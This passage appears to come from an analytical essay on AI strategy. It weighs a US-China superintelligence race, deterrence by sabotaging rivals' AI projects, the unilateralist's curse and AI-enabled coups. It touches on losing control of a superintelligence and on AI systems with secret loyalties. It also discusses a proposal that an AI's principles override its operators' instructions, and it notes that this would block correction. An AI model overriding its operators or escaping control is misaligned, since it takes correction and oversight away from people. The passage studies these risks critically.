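The answer to the first possibility is too quick. The United States might race now because it expects China to grasp the importance of superintelligence only when it is too late to catch up. Or China might already understand the threat but not dare to attack a nuclear power.

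Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that China would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and political leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a nuclear state going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

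Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But the players knew the technology would arrive, whereas real leaders would have to decide without knowing that.

A system that can defeat every army in the world can also defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. Katzke and Futerman also argue, less convincingly, that losing control would be more likely, because a decisive advantage requires capabilities to improve too fast for rivals to keep up. That would leave little time to invent new methods of control. This doesn't apply if a country gets ahead over many years through faster economic growth, as Davidson thinks possible. Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely because rivals would see it coming and interfere.

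The few people who controlled the system would threaten democracy because they would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A superintelligence could help them watch and control people. Nobody can police a country with atomic bombs, so the American nuclear monopoly, which gave President Truman enormous power without ending democracy, is not a counterexample.

Combining the dangers can change the decision. In one of the paper's examples, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. But suppose building it also brings a 5% chance of war and a 10% chance of ending American democracy. The chance that all goes well is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 77%. The 23% chance of failure is higher than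 the 20% risk from holding back.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is the only reading of their table that fits their definition. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. They chose the numbers only as an illustration, but in general, the worse a race would be for both sides, the less trust a state needs before restraint makes sense.

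The paper is too hopeful about monitoring. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI development. That is plausible for a secret government programme, but by 2026 the companies with the most powerful AI were pursuing superintelligence openly and selling products from the same data centres. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian AI look alike. Their warning about racing can still be right even if a race is harder to avoid than they think.

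### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, reach a similar conclusion but dispute the assumption, made in most arguments for dominance, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see little public sign of this. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that "US-associated actors" are almost entirely responsible for the story. Many of those actors are technology companies, which stand to gain from it. The American government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. But if Americans keep insisting that there is a race, China may feel it has to join.

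Nobody outside the Chinese government can rule out a secret project, so the lack of public evidence for one weakens the case for racing but does not refute it.

Rendall and colleagues also list what Aschenbrenner's plan requires. China must not attack while the United States is building superintelligence. The United States must then be able to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or to disarm it at an acceptable cost. And the American government must want a safety regime. They doubt this last point because the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern about alignment. How carefully a democracy uses superintelligence will depend on which government is in office at the time.

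They would prefer states to share what they learn about safety, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use nuclear weapons without authorisation. If one country finds a solution and shares it, every country can use it. If five countries each have an independent 20% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%.

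### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack can be a source of stability. They fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction*, the remedy they propose, any state that tries to dominate the others with AI should expect them to sabotage its project, at first by hacking it and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Each state then needs only the ability to sabotage its rivals' projects, and doesn't have to trust those rivals or be strong enough to rule them.

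The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack everybody can see, while a saboteur has to strike before a rival finishes, using incomplete intelligence about what it is building. Suppose a government has a 2% chance at each monthly intelligence review of wrongly concluding that a rival is about to succeed. Over three years, it has about a 52% chance of ordering at least one attack by mistake.

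Sabotage may also fail. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009. Its makers knew exactly which machines they wanted to break, yet by common estimates it destroyed only about a tenth of them. An AI developer can keep copies of its model in several places and carry on after losing one data centre. It can also protect itself by building underground or spreading its work over many sites, but rivals will then find it harder to see what it is doing and may become more inclined to attack early.

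*The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy* both depend on whether a nuclear state would attack. If it would, seeking dominance is very dangerous, but the threat may persuade everyone to stop. If it wouldn't, racing carries less risk of war, and sabotage is a weaker deterrent. Someone who dismisses the risk of war therefore can't also rely on sabotage to hold rivals back.

A would be more exposed to sabotage than a state, because it couldn't retaliate and would depend on its own government for protection.

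### When everyone thinks they are the careful one

All of this assumes that the developer has judged its own carefulness correctly. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain that when several people can each take an action that affects everybody, the action tends to happen more often than it should. Even if they all mean well, some will overestimate the benefits, and whoever overestimates them most is the most likely to act.

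Suppose five developers could each attempt a pivotal act. Each estimates the value of an attempt with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The table compares a harmful attempt, with a true value of −1, to a beneficial one, with a true value of +1.

| Rule | Chance that somebody makes the harmful attempt | Chance that somebody makes the good attempt |
|---|---|---|
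| Any developer acts if its own estimate is above 0 | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any developer acts if its own estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One developer acts if at least three of the five have estimates above 0 | 3% | 97% |

With the first rule, each of the five developers has only a 16% chance of wrongly favouring the harmful attempt, but there is a 58% chance that at least one will. With ten developers, it would be 82%. A vote almost eliminates the problem and rarely blocks a good attempt. The second rule is useful if the developers can't talk to one another. Under it, each developer assumes that it may be the most optimistic of the five, and so demands a larger benefit before it acts.

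Real developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they may all make the same mistake, which a vote wouldn't correct. They might also vote for their own commercial advantage. On the other hand, a race probably makes the curse worse than the table shows, because a developer that underestimates the danger will spend less time on testing and so is more likely to finish first.

The curse also works in reverse when any single party can block something. If a treaty needs everyone's consent, the government most pessimistic about it decides the outcome. Giving every developer a veto over everything would create the same problem. The curse is instead a reason for A to ask well-informed people who don't work for A, including some who would rather A failed, whether they agree that it should have this power.

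### Abuse of the power

Even a careful developer might misuse the power to stop others, or lose it to somebody who would. Past rulers needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because special forces would not storm the building where Yeltsin was holding out. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. They are particularly concerned about AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

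Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. This would make a coup harder, but it could also prevent operators from correcting a system that has misunderstood the principles. Katzke and Futerman expect that resolving this conflict would take research and public debate, and a secret race would allow little of either.

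Whether the project belongs to a company or a government also matters. A company that hacks or destroys its rivals' computers is committing crimes, however good its reasons. A government has more authority at home, but the United Nations Charter forbids it to use force against other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A state could claim that stopping a foreign AI project was self-defence, but many other states would probably disagree.

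### What a proponent would have to show

Somebody who still thinks that A should seek the power to stop others would need good evidence for five claims:

1. **A's lead is large enough.** A must be able to finish its system, test it and use it before B finishes. With a three-month lead, A can't even finish its safer design first.
2. **A can control the system while using it against others.** Tests in which the system answers questions or writes software aren't enough, because stopping a foreign project means letting it act in places that A can't supervise.
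3. **The act is limited.** A should be able to say in advance which projects it would stop, by what means and for how long. "Whatever is necessary" would give A a claim to govern everyone.
4. **A has lawful authority.** At a minimum, its own government and courts must have approved the act and be able to stop it. If it affects other countries, they need a say too.
5. **A can give the power up.** Somebody other than A must be able to make sure that it does.

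A requires all five to be true. A proponent who is 80% sure of each, for independent reasons, should be only about 33% sure that all five are true.

The last claim may be the hardest to support. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for emergencies and limited them to six months. For about three centuries, dictators gave up the office on time. Then Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies that nobody else in Rome could defeat, so nobody could hold them to the old limit. A system strong enough to stop every other AI project would put A in the same position. So before the system became that strong, A would have to hand the means of switching it off to people who don't answer to A.
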